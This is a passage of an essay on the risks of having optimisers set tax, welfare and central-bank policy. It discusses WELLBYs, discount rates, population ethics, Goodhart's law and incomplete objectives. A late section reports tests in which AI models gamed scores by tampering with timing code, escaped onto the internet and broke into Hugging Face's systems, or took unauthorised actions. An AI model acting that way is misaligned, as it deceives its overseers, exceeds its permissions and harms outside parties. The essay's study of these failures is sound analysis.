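Even if everybody spaces the points evenly, a point may represent a larger change in satisfaction for one person than for another. Suppose Anna uses the whole scale and Boris never goes below 5 or above 8. The same improvement might raise her score by two points and his by 0.6. Maximising the sum of scores would then favour Anna only because she uses more of the scale. This is the problem of units that Harsanyi's theorem left open. Kaiser and Oswald's main results do not address it, because they come from comparing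 each person with themselves in other years.

In 2023, Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and colleagues tried to directly measure differences in how people use rating scales. They asked more than 3,000 people "calibration questions", which should have the same answer for everyone, such as how they would rate an image or a described person's life. If Anna consistently rates the same things higher than Boris does, researchers can adjust her other answers to account for this. The differences were substantial and related to characteristics such as age. Correcting for them changed some standard results but not others.

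If old or religious people tend to report higher numbers for the same level of satisfaction, a system that directs help to people with low scores will give them too little. Calibrating scores using people's ratings of images could reduce this bias, but it requires assuming that people who rate images generously are equally generous when rating their own lives.

### Getting used to hardship

In the 1980s Amartya Sen objected that people in lasting deprivation learn to want less. A landless labourer or an oppressed wife may take pleasure in small mercies and report a satisfied life, because wanting what they cannot have would be unbearable. A government that judged need by reported satisfaction would then conclude that they need little.

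How far people adapt depends on the hardship. Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found in 2008 that Britons who became disabled later regained between 30% and 50% of the satisfaction they had lost. According to HM Treasury, people do not adapt to unemployment at all. Their satisfaction stays about 0.46 points lower for as long as they are unemployed, in addition to any effect of the lost income. At £13,000 a point, the 0.46-point drop is equivalent to losing £5,980 a year.

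Ten years of unemployment would therefore mean a loss of 4.6 WELLBYs. A disability that lowered life satisfaction by one point in the first year and by half a point in each of the next nine would mean a loss of 5.5, compared with 10 if people never adapted. The system would value preventing the disability at little more than half of what the first year's figures suggest.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what changed. If disabled people really come to enjoy life almost as much as before, the lower figure accurately measures how they feel. But they may instead have changed what they mean by an 8, for example by comparing themselves with other disabled people. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik point out that Ukrainians reported about as much life satisfaction during the war as before it, which is hard to explain unless people reinterpret the scale when circumstances change.

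Sen's objection applies in both cases, because he thinks a deprived person lacks something important even if she has truly made peace with it. Supporters of maximising reported satisfaction can answer that it is presumptuous to overrule her view of her own life. Their answer is a good reason to listen to her, but a weak reason to withhold a clinic she has never thought to ask for.

An optimiser could also exploit adaptation. If low expectations raise reported satisfaction, keeping people from learning what others have may cost less than giving them the same. Norway put its tax records online in 2001, which made it easy to look up a neighbour's income. Ricardo Perez-Truglia estimated that this widened the gap in life satisfaction between richer and poorer Norwegians by 21%. An optimiser designed to protect the satisfaction of the poor might therefore have kept the records hard to find.

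### Income and happiness

The economist Richard Easterlin reported in 1974 that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier since the 1940s, although they had become much richer. Later, in the General Social Survey, about 30% of Americans called themselves "very happy" in both 1972 and 2018, although real GDP per person roughly doubled between those years.

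Easterlin's explanation is that people judge their income by comparing it with other people's. A raise for one worker makes that worker happier, but if everybody gets the same raise, nobody moves ahead of anyone else.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed Easterlin's finding in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries are more satisfied, and that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income at about the same rate between countries as within them. They also found that satisfaction has usually risen as countries' economies grew. Japan's survey had changed the wording of its question several times, which weakened a famous example of growth without rising happiness. They accepted that the United States had not become happier. Easterlin replied that many of their comparisons cover such short periods that they reflect recessions and recoveries,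 when income and happiness move together, and that the link disappears over longer periods.

Prati and Senik offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They used old American surveys in which people also rated their lives as they had been some years earlier, and concluded that people redefine the scale as life improves. After correcting for this, they found that American well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. The correction relies on memory, and people may remember the past as worse than it felt at the time.

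In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that Americans' daily mood stopped improving above an income of about $75,000 a year, while their ratings of life as a whole kept rising. Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit in 2021, using a phone app that asked people how they felt at random moments. In 2023 he and Kahneman reanalysed the data and found a limit only among the least happy fifth of people. A planner that maximised mood could have had a strong case for taxing incomes above $75,000 under the 2010 finding, but the reanalysis removed much of that case.

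These estimates can determine how a ministry spends its budget. In the earlier example, the ministry could give a million workers a tax cut of €1,000 each or treat 100,000 poor residents in new clinics. Suppose the workers each earn €30,000 and treatment raises each patient's satisfaction by 0.3 points for a year.

| Effect of 1% more income | WELLBYs from the tax cut | WELLBYs from the clinics |
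|---|---|---|
| 0.02 points | about 64,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.003 points | about 10,000 | 30,000 |

The tax cut is better under the Treasury's upper estimate of the effect of income on life satisfaction, and the clinics are better under the weaker estimate. If Easterlin is right, even the weaker estimate overstates the benefit of the tax cut, because neighbours who did not receive it would feel poorer. HM Treasury acknowledges that its conversion between money and satisfaction ignores this effect.

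### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes on his brain would believe he was writing a great novel or making friends. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and be in contact with reality, not just feel as if we were.

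The thought experiment was aimed at the view that only experiences matter, so it applies most directly to questions about how happy people were yesterday. But it also applies to life satisfaction. A man in the tank who believed his life was a triumph would rate it at 10, though he might have rated it at 2 if he had known the truth beforehand.

The refusal may partly reflect attachment to the life people already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard told students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and asked if they wanted to leave. Only about half did. If contact with reality were all that mattered to people, nearly everyone would probably have wanted to leave.

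Still, half is a lot of people for an objective to disregard. Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones found something similar in a 2012 survey about more ordinary choices, such as between a better-paid job and one that allowed more sleep. Most people chose the option they expected to make them happier, but a consistent minority did not, partly because of their sense of purpose, control over their lives and their family's happiness. A government has no tank, but it can supply sedatives, flattering news and cheap entertainment. An optimiser that counts only survey answers could use these to raise its score unless its designers added a constraint against doing so.

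### When the survey becomes the score

The evidence so far comes from surveys in which respondents had little reason to lie and officials had little reason to influence them. Both groups would have more reason to do so if tax rates and budgets depended on the answers, an instance of Goodhart's law.

A national survey is also too coarse to judge most programmes. With 200,000 answers, the margin of error for average satisfaction is about 0.01 points. The programme that produced 2,000 WELLBYs would raise the average across some 55 million British adults by 0.00004 points. A change of 0.01 points is worth about £7 billion a year at the Treasury's value for a WELLBY, so smaller effects would be hard to detect. The system would have to rely on trials with the people a programme serves, who would know that their answers could decide whether the programme continued.

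Officials can pressure respondents. British universities compete on the results of the National Student Survey, and in 2008 a recording emerged of staff at Kingston University in London urging students to rate their course highly because a bad result would make their degrees worth less to employers. The students therefore had their own reason to give high marks. If the system instead sends money to places with low scores, residents gain by exaggerating their misery. Anonymous answers protect people from a local official but don't remove this incentive.

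The wording and order of the questions also affect reported life satisfaction. Deaton found that Americans who first answered questions about politics rated their lives lower, and that the drop was larger than the one during the worst of the 2008 financial crisis. Whoever controls the questionnaire could therefore produce an apparent recovery by moving one question.

A system could also raise the score through timing. HM Treasury notes that a one-off event is likely to affect reported satisfaction only if the survey follows very soon afterwards. A system that learned this by trial and error would hold festivals or pay rebates in the week before the interviews and put off road repairs until the week after. Interviewing people on random days throughout the year, without telling the system when, would remove most of this advantage. The score would still leave out benefits that arrive in 20 years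 unless respondents already expect them.

The score also depends on who answers. Household surveys usually leave out people in prisons, care homes and hostels. Suppose 90 residents of a small town rate their lives at 8 and ten rate theirs at 3, for an average of 7.5. If those ten move into institutions or stop responding, the average rises to 8 although nobody's life has improved. To prevent this, the designers could follow a fixed group of people wherever they go and compare their later answers with their earlier ones, but they would still need a rule for those who die.

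## Future people, population size and borders

A survey of life satisfaction covers only people who already live in the country. Taxes, public debt and investment also affect their descendants, foreigners, and people who will exist only under some policies. An objective has to specify which of these people count and how much weight to give later benefits.

The discount rate can determine whether an optimiser funds public spending through taxes or debt. Suppose a government borrows €1,000 at an interest rate of 2% above inflation and repays €1,811 in 30 years. At a discount rate of 1.4% a year, the repayment counts as about €1,190 today, so an optimiser would raise taxes now instead of borrowing. At 5.5%, it counts as about €360, so the optimiser would borrow as much as lenders allowed.

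### The Ramsey formula

Economists often choose the discount rate with a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who did the underlying work in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η is the inequality aversion from Atkinson's formula. The remaining term, δ, is the rate of pure time preference, which discounts future well-being itself simply because it comes later.

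The ηg term follows from the welfare weight on an extra euro, c^(−η). If consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1, that weight falls by about 2% a year. After a century of such growth, people would be about seven times as rich as we are, and an extra euro would do them about a seventh as much good.

This reasoning applies to money but not to life satisfaction, because a point of life satisfaction is already a unit of well-being. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for Britain's Treasury, explain that the Treasury has discounted health at 1.5% instead of its usual 3.5% because it left out the two percentage points for growing wealth. A programmer who applied the 3.5% rate to WELLBYs would count a point in 50 years as 0.18 of a point today. With a δ of 0.5% and no other discount, the same point would count as 0.78.

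### Stern against Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government and recommended large, early cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, favoured a slower start. Much of their disagreement came from using different discount rates.

| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
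| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

The difference in δ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 points between the two rates, though people often describe this as a dispute about δ. With Nordhaus's δ and his own η and g, Stern would have valued the $1 million at about $63,000.

Nordhaus chose δ and η together so that the formula matched the returns investors earn. If capital earns 5.5%, $249,000 grows to over $52 million in a century, so a government that instead spends it on a project worth $1 million to people at that time makes them poorer. This is a good argument if somebody would make the investment and leave it alone for a hundred years. It also depends on which return you use, and 5.5% is roughly what risky capital earns. Freeman and Groom report that in June 2026 inflation-protected British government bonds yielded about 2% over 30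 to 40 years. At 2%, $1 million a century from now is worth $138,000 today, which is much closer to Stern's figure than to Nordhaus's.

A ministry that gave each man an even chance of being right would value the benefit at about $127,000, the average of their two figures. That corresponds to a single rate of 2.1%, well below the midpoint of 3.45%, because the value calculated at the high rate adds almost nothing to the average after a century. For a benefit one year away, the ministry would use a rate close to the midpoint. Several governments use discount rates that decline with time for similar reasons, though their uncertainty is usually about future growth.

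### Whether later well-being counts for less

Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible". The usual reason is impartiality, since discounting people for their date of birth seems no more justified than discounting them for their sex or birthplace. Small rates also have extreme effects over long periods. At Nordhaus's rate of 1.5%, one death today counts as much as nearly three million deaths a thousand years from now. CETEx's *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting* recommends a pure time preference rate (δ) of zero on these moral grounds.

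The Stern Review discounts future welfare by 0.1% a year because humanity might die out before the benefits arrive. The rate implies about a 10% chance of extinction within a century. It is compatible with impartiality because the welfare of anyone alive then still counts in full.

Kenneth Arrow, another Nobel laureate, objected that setting δ to zero would require too much sacrifice from people alive today. Partha Dasgupta of Cambridge illustrated the problem with a simple model economy in which savings earn 4% a year and technology never improves. Stern's values of δ and η imply that people in this economy should save 97.5% of their income. Discounting future well-being more heavily, by raising δ to 1.5%, lowers the figure to 62.5%. Keeping δ at 0.1% and raising η to 2 lowers it to about 49%. The objection therefore supports a higher η at least as well as a higher δ.

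Arrow also thought that people may care more about themselves and their children than about strangers. That could justify giving gradually less weight to the first few generations, but hardly a constant yearly rate of decline, because people don't care more about those living 500 years from now than about those living 501 years from now. Another argument for δ is that voters are impatient and a democratic government should perhaps reflect that, but the future people harmed by this impatience cannot vote.

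Freeman and Groom treat 0 and 0.5% as the plausible values and recommend keeping the Treasury's 0.5%, though they acknowledge that good estimates of social preferences are scarce. At 0.5%, the well-being of someone living a century from now counts about 61% as much as ours.

### Three jobs for η

In the Ramsey formula, η measures aversion to uneven consumption over time. It also measures aversion to inequality between people alive at the same time and, when the objective is to maximise expected utility, aversion to risk. The table shows what each value of η implies for all three, with δ at 0.5% and growth at 1.5%.

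| η | Weight on €1 for someone with half the income | Discount rate | Certain income as good as an even chance of 50 or 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0% | 70.7 |
| 1.25 | 2.4 | 2.4% | 69.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5% | 66.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 15.5% | 54.0 |

Something like the last row seems necessary to explain returns in financial markets, though it may look absurd. In 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott found that even with η at 10, a standard model could explain an extra return on shares of at most 0.35 percentage points a year over safe assets. American shares had earned about six points extra. If η is set to match investors' caution, the same number makes the objective give almost no weight to anyone except the poor, or to anything beyond the next decade or two. Freeman and Groom had a milder version of this problem. The standard model gave them a very low premium for risky public projects,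 so they added the possibility of rare economic disasters and then consulted surveys, market data and other countries' guidance before settling on 1%.

Using one η for both inequality and time can also undervalue benefits to people who will still be poor in the future. Suppose an official raises η from 1 to 2 because she cares about poverty. With Stern's other figures, the discount rate rises to 2.7% and the $1 million benefit is now worth about $70,000. She may accept this, since people in a century will probably be richer on average. But if the benefit goes to farmers who will still be poorer than the taxpayers who pay for it today, a higher η should make it more valuable. The formula makes it less valuable because g is an average, so her objective needs separate welfare weights for the farmers.

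Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a method in 1989 that gives risk and time separate parameters, and a designer could add a third for inequality. A single η should be enough for all three if it only describes how quickly extra money becomes less useful to a person as they get richer. If η also includes a moral priority for the worst off, or a view about how cautious a government should be, there is no reason to expect the three values to agree. Britain's Treasury has used 1 for time and 1.3 for inequality. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both, largely for simplicity.

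### Total and average well-being

Policy can also change how many people there will be. Suppose a country has ten million people with a well-being of 7 each, and a child subsidy leads to 100,000 extra people with a well-being of 6, without making anyone else worse off. Total well-being rises by 600,000, while the average falls to 6.99. An optimiser that maximises the total would pay the subsidy, but one that maximises the average would not, even though the extra people would be glad to be alive.

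Maximizing average welfare has even worse implications. If a million people live in agony at a welfare level of −10, adding another million at −8 raises the average to −9, so creating a million miserable lives counts as an improvement.

The total view has its own well-known problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It implies that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living. For example, the total view ranks a trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each above ten billion people with a wellbeing of 90 each, because their total is a trillion rather than 900 billion.

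Rejecting the total view does not avoid the problem, because Parfit could reach much the same conclusion in small steps. For example, a population might start with ten people, each at a welfare level of 10. Adding ten more at 4, who harm nobody and are glad to exist, hardly seems to make things worse. Moving everyone to 8 then raises both total welfare and equality. Twenty people at 8 therefore seem at least as good as ten at 10, and repeating the steps leads to an enormous population with very little welfare each.

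Some economists subtract a critical level from each person's well-being before adding up the results. With a critical level of 6.5, the child subsidy scores −50,000, so under this objective, adding 100,000 good lives is a harm. Other researchers would accept the repugnant conclusion. Twenty-nine philosophers and economists argued jointly in 2021 that a theory of population ethics can be worth taking seriously even if it leads to that conclusion.

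A ministry that maximised total life satisfaction would also have to decide the rating at which life has zero value. The Treasury assumed a rating of 1 for the WELLBY. Raising that to 2 would halve the value assigned to the life of someone who rates it at 3, from two points to one.

### A migrant who lowers the average

Immigration changes a country's population without creating new people. Suppose nine residents each have an income of 50, and a migrant's income rises from 10 to 30 when he joins them.

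| Objective | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average income in the country | 50 | 48 |
| Average income of the nine original residents | 50 | 50 |
| Total income in the country | 450 | 480 |
| Average income of all ten people | 46 | 48 |

The national average falls although nobody is worse off. It would still fall to 48 if the migrant paid 5 in tax and the government shared this among the nine residents, which would leave all ten people better off than before he moved. If the other people in his old country have incomes of 5, his departure lowers the average there too. An optimiser that maximised national average income would keep him out, and could raise the average further by paying poor residents to leave.

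The fall to 48 comes entirely from comparing two different groups of people. Real migration can also affect wages, rents and public services, and a sensible objective would count those effects.

Counting only the original residents avoids this mistake but creates another, because the migrant's taxes would count as a benefit and his medical treatment only as a cost. In Saez's terms, the welfare weight on newcomers is zero, so the optimiser would tax them to raise as much revenue as possible. The designers would have to decide when a newcomer starts to count, and whether his children count from birth.

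With η at 1, the optimiser would send much of a rich country's budget abroad if it counted everyone in the world equally, because a euro for someone living on €1,000 a year would count as much as €30 for someone on €30,000. Charles Beitz argued in 1979 that Rawls's reasoning about undeserved talents also applies to the country where a person happens to live, though Rawls did not apply maximin across borders. Many people think that a government owes more to those who elect it, pay its taxes and obey its laws, but that doesn't show that foreigners should count for nothing.

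### How governments set the numbers

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues Circular A-4, which tells federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. It covers time, inequality and borders. The 2003 version used discount rates of 3% and 7%. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with 2%, and the White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) explains that the new rate would automatically follow a moving average of government bond yields. For very long-term effects, the rate fell gradually to 1.1%, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

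The 2023 version also let agencies weight benefits by income, using an η of 1.4, so that a dollar for a household on half the median income could count as $2.64. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*, it also set out when agencies could consider effects on the rest of the world. This matters most for greenhouse gases, which do much of their damage abroad.

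*What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) finds that the nine outside reviewers mostly considered all three changes ill-advised. *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* calls the income weights the most problematic part, because they turn a test of efficiency into something else. Blomquist wanted the main analysis to cover American citizens and residents, with weighted results only as a supplement. He worried that a single weighted total hides the separate effects on efficiency and distribution. That worry is reasonable, but an unweighted total also weights people's gains and losses, by counting every dollar equally.

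The reviewers saw a draft discount rate of 1.7%, which OMB then raised to 2%. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* claims wide expert support for 2%. In a 2018 survey of about 200 specialists, which Freeman and Groom helped to run, more than three-quarters did consider that rate acceptable.

President Trump ordered the circular's withdrawal soon after taking office, and *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. If the flood barrier in the earlier example cost $1 billion and prevented $3 billion of damage in 40 years, its benefit would be worth $1.36 billion under the 2023 guidance, but $0.92 billion or $0.2 billion at the reinstated rates. An automated system that took its discount rate from the circular would have approved the barrier in January 2025 and rejected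 it in March, without any new evidence about floods.

Britain has moved the other way. Its 3.5% rate consisted of 0.5% for δ, 2% for growth with η at 1, and 1% for catastrophic risk. Freeman and Groom lowered growth to 1.5%, raised η to 1.25 and subtracted half a percentage point for rare disasters, which gives 1.875%. They rounded this to 2% after comparing it with bond yields and expert opinion, then added one percentage point because most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well. For projects that bring their benefits in catastrophes, such as preparing for pandemics, they recommended 1.5%. Beyond 125 years they would drop discount rates and analyse welfare directly, because tiny changes in the rate would affect the result more than anything else.

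In September 2026, the Treasury announced that it would cut the rate to 3% as part of a plan to boost investment, and said it wanted to give transport and housing projects a "fairer hearing" (Parashuraman, Reuters). Chancellor John Healey confirmed the new rate in the autumn Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and will review the rate every five years.

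## What goes wrong when an incomplete objective is optimised

Any objective that a ministry or central bank can write down leaves something out. The omission often does little harm while officials treat the objective as one guide among several, but it matters much more when a system searches for the policy that scores highest on that objective.

### Goodhart's law

British monetary policy is the classic case. In the early 1970s, economists at the Bank of England estimated equations linking the amount of money people held to their incomes and to interest rates. Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* quotes an earlier judgement that such equations were accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy". In 1971 the authorities lifted their ceilings on bank lending and planned to steer money growth through interest rates instead. Banks began to compete for deposits, and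 the broader measures of money grew much faster than the equations implied.

Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". The paper, first published in 1975 when he was an adviser at the Bank, contains what economists now call Goodhart's law: a pattern that holds in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*).

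In 1980 the British government set targets for £M3, a measure of cash and sterling bank deposits. *The 1981 Budget* points out that the link between £M3 and inflation had broken down in the 1970s, and that ministers relied instead on the target's effect on confidence and expectations. In the first year £M3 grew nearly twice as fast as the top of its target range, yet inflation fell from 18% in 1980 to under 5% in 1983. In 1986 the Bank of England's *Financial change and broad money* admitted that its record of setting and meeting such targets was "less than impressive".

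People now use Goodhart's law for several different failures, and British policy suffered from all of them. Even hitting the £M3 target exactly would have been useful only for its effect on prices and jobs. The relationship between £M3 and inflation also broke down. Finally, banks gamed the measure. For much of the 1970s the Bank of England penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too quickly, so they kept lending going outside £M3 by arranging for companies to borrow from outside investors with a bank's guarantee.

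Each failure needs a different repair. If the proxy was never the same as the goal, the objective needs more terms. GDP, for example, omits leisure even when statisticians measure it honestly. The link between the proxy and the goal can also break without anybody cheating, either because people's expectations change, as Lucas argued, or because a search goes beyond the range of past data, as with Friedman's turbine blade. New data may help in these cases. Gaming requires someone who gains from a misleading score, like the simulated high earners who shifted income between tax years. The remedy is auditing or a measure that is harder to manipulate.

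### Two services, one of them measured

An incomplete objective can do harm even if its measures track what they are meant to track and nobody games them. Suppose a ministry divides a budget of 10 between two services. It spends a on one that it measures, such as operations, and b on one that it does not, such as care for people with dementia. The true value to the public is √a + √b, so both services matter equally and each extra euro spent on either does less good than the last. The automated system optimises only √a.

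| Spent on the measured service | System's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

An even split gives the highest true value, 4.47. The system instead spends everything on the measured service, which raises its score by 41% but lowers the true value by 29% compared with an even split.

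Most of the harm comes from the last units the system moves. If the ministry starts by spending 4 units on the measured service, moving the first unit makes the public better off. Moving from 5 to 6 lowers public welfare by only 0.02, but moving from 9 to 10 lowers it by 0.84, or 37 times as much. A pilot that moved one unit would have looked like a success and given almost no evidence of what happens when the system controls the whole budget.

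### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a more general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person wants more of each of several features of the world but can include only some of them in a machine's objective. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another, and each feature has a minimum level. The machine keeps raising its score towards the highest attainable level while the objective stays fixed.

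If the machine settles on a final state, every feature the objective doesn't mention, such as dementia care in the example, ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it a little, put the freed resources into something the objective does mention, and score higher.

The main theorem gives conditions under which the person's total well-being eventually falls below any given level, whichever features the objective includes. First, at least one omitted feature must have a low enough floor. Second, the outcomes that are both feasible and at least as good as a given level must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce such a set. Without it, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete objective that the machine pursues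 to the limit without such a loss.

In the two-service example, the loss stops at 3.16 because spending cannot go below zero and √0 is zero. If the true value were log a + log b, it would fall without limit as b approached zero. That formula may be more accurate for a service like clean water. The severity of the harm therefore depends on the lowest level a service can reach, which a law guaranteeing a minimum service raises.

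The assumption about trade-offs is the most doubtful one for a government. A good left out of the objective can help to produce one that is included. A system that maximised GDP would have a reason to keep children healthy, because they become workers, but not to look after pensioners. Governments also waste money, so an optimiser may at first raise its score by cutting waste, without making anyone worse off. The theorem allows for this early improvement but does not specify how long it lasts. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a system that ranks online content makes users better off at first and worse off later.

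### Employees with unmeasured duties

Economists had already found something similar in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss plans to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend more time on the skills in the test and less on curiosity and clear writing. (One teacher in South Carolina went further in 1989 and gave her pupils the answers.)

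In the formal model, a worker divides limited attention between tasks. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how careful he is, and the job is worthless without any care. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the homeowner should pay a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time, because any bonus would draw all of the builder's attention to speed.

Paying teachers a fixed wage works because people will do some work without a bonus and will follow reasonable instructions about how to divide their time. A pure optimiser with nothing to maximise has no basis for choosing one budget over another, so a ministry cannot use the equivalent of a fixed wage. A language model that follows written instructions may be a little closer to a salaried teacher, although developers also train such models partly with rewards.

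Another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's conclusions applies better to automated policy. They recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong incentives only in the first. A ministry could let a system optimise the schedule for road repairs while people decide how much to spend on dementia care. Someone would still have to decide how much of the budget the system gets.

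### The Bank of England bot

In VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence as a central banker*, the economists Jón Daníelsson, Robert Macrae and Andreas Uthemann apply these worries to "BoB", an imagined Bank of England bot. They expect BoB to do well at routine supervision, such as checking banks' daily risks, where a rulebook exists and similar events recur often. But they object to putting it in charge of preventing and managing financial crises.

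BoB would need a fixed objective, and in a system as complex as finance, a fixed objective leads to unexpected behaviour. One example is EURISKO, a program that won a naval war game in the 1980s by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could move faster. A human admiral would know not to do this without being told. A bot told to raise the average health of the banking system might likewise let the weakest banks fail during a panic.

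An automated policy system would have few systemic crises to learn from. According to Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), the typical OECD country is in a systemic crisis one year in 43. At that rate, the OECD's 38 members would have about 44 crisis years between them in half a century, and many of those belong to the single crisis that began in 2008. Crises also differ in their details. Regulators learned only after the 2008 crisis that its main channel was the way banks had packaged risky mortgages, so they hadn't known beforehand which data to collect.

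Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, ask how anyone would turn "keep the financial system stable" into a concrete objective. In practice, officials and politicians work out what they want during a crisis. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, American authorities decided over a weekend to protect all its depositors, including those with far more than the insured limit of $250,000. An objective written in 2022 would not have specified how much that protection was worth.

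Finally, BoB would face banks that want to take hidden risks. BoB has to watch the whole financial system, while such a bank needs to find only one gap. By observing BoB's decisions repeatedly, the bank can work out what BoB is maximising. Programmers could make some of BoB's responses random, but supervisors are supposed to treat similar banks alike, and the banks could eventually learn the probabilities.

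This argument is more persuasive for crises than for interest rates. A central bank sets its rate about eight times a year and can later compare inflation with its target, and the VoxEU column acknowledges that some ambiguity is normal in monetary policy. The column's claim that humans can adjust their objectives and BoB cannot is also less true of current systems, because an operator can give a language model new instructions in seconds, provided somebody knows what they should be.

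### Traps for a predictable central bank

At the Jackson Hole conference of central bankers in August 2026, Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier warned that a central bank's predictability "arms the opponent". *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes how this could work. If traders know that the central bank will step in whenever markets seize up, the markets look safe and traders borrow more. The extra debt makes the system fragile, and the central bank has no choice but to cut rates or buy bonds. Traders could even build such a position deliberately. AI would help them, because a central bank's speeches and minutes are good training data, while officials may be unable to interpret what AI traders are doing.

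Brunnermeier suggests strict, simple rules, which leave fewer gaps to exploit. Where a central bank wants to keep traders guessing, he suggests genuine randomness within announced limits. He presents such exploitation as a bad scenario worth preparing for, and thinks AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh the risks.

His warning concerns different information from the case for a machine that publishes its objective so that everyone believes in 2% inflation. Workers and firms benefit from knowing the inflation target, while speculators benefit from knowing exactly when a rescue will come. A central bank can announce the target without revealing the timing of a rescue, but an optimiser with a published objective and a known model would reveal both.

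Brunnermeier and the VoxEU column appear to disagree about random rescues, but I think both have a point. Randomness deters people from relying on a rescue, because a trader who learns that rescues happen half the time still does not know whether the next failing bank will be rescued. It doesn't answer the objection about fairness, since one of two identical banks would fail by chance.

### Whether committees do better

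Human policymakers share several of these faults. Officials chose the £M3 target, and the VoxEU column concedes that people miss unforeseen dangers just as BoB would. Danielsson and Uthemann add that humans also make more mistakes when the relevant events are rare. Committees are also fairly easy to predict. *Disagreement about Monetary Policy* (Sastry, 2026) estimates from American data that markets get the Fed's policy rule only slightly wrong. Brunnermeier himself notes that in 2008 and 2023 the authorities stepped in when tensions rose, as traders might have expected.

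In *Discussion of Brunnermeier’s “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”*, Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, asks whether people are less prone than AI to pursuing the wrong goals or being unable to explain themselves. He points out that finance already has safeguards against both problems, including capital requirements, supervision and limits on borrowing. He also argues that a variety of AI models would make traders' behaviour less coordinated.

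Although the comparison is fair, an optimiser with a bad target is riskier than a committee with one. A committee considers a handful of options, and some of its members usually object to the strangest. An optimiser can search millions and tends to select those where the score and the goal differ most. Officials also abandoned £M3 themselves, although it took them several years, whereas an optimiser would keep pursuing its target until someone reprogrammed it.

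### How often current systems chase the score

In tests, AI systems have pursued the score instead of the task, and how often they do so depends heavily on the setting. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, for example by tampering with the program that timed its code. On a broader set of software tasks the figure was under 1%. One likely reason for the difference is that the model could see how the scoring worked in the first set.

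More capable models have since gone further. Brunnermeier reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for solutions to the test. He also cites a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Both tests used models whose usual safeguards had been weakened, and the 8% includes any unauthorised action, whether or not it was meant to raise a score. These figures don't show how often an AI that set taxes would do the same.

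### Constraints and penalties for change

The simplest remedy is a constraint. If the ministry in the example requires the system to spend at least 2 on the unmeasured service, the true value is 4.24, which is 95% of the best possible. Even a minimum of 1 recovers nearly two-thirds of the loss. A rough minimum works well here because the first euros spent on a neglected service do the most good.

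However, the ministry must know that the service exists and matters, and it can enforce only what it can observe. A minimum budget for dementia care does not guarantee kind nurses. An optimiser can also exploit a badly measured constraint. Brunnermeier's example is value-at-risk, a common limit on trading losses. A 99% limit caps the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. A strategy that loses €1 billion on 0.9% of days and makes money on the rest would satisfy it.

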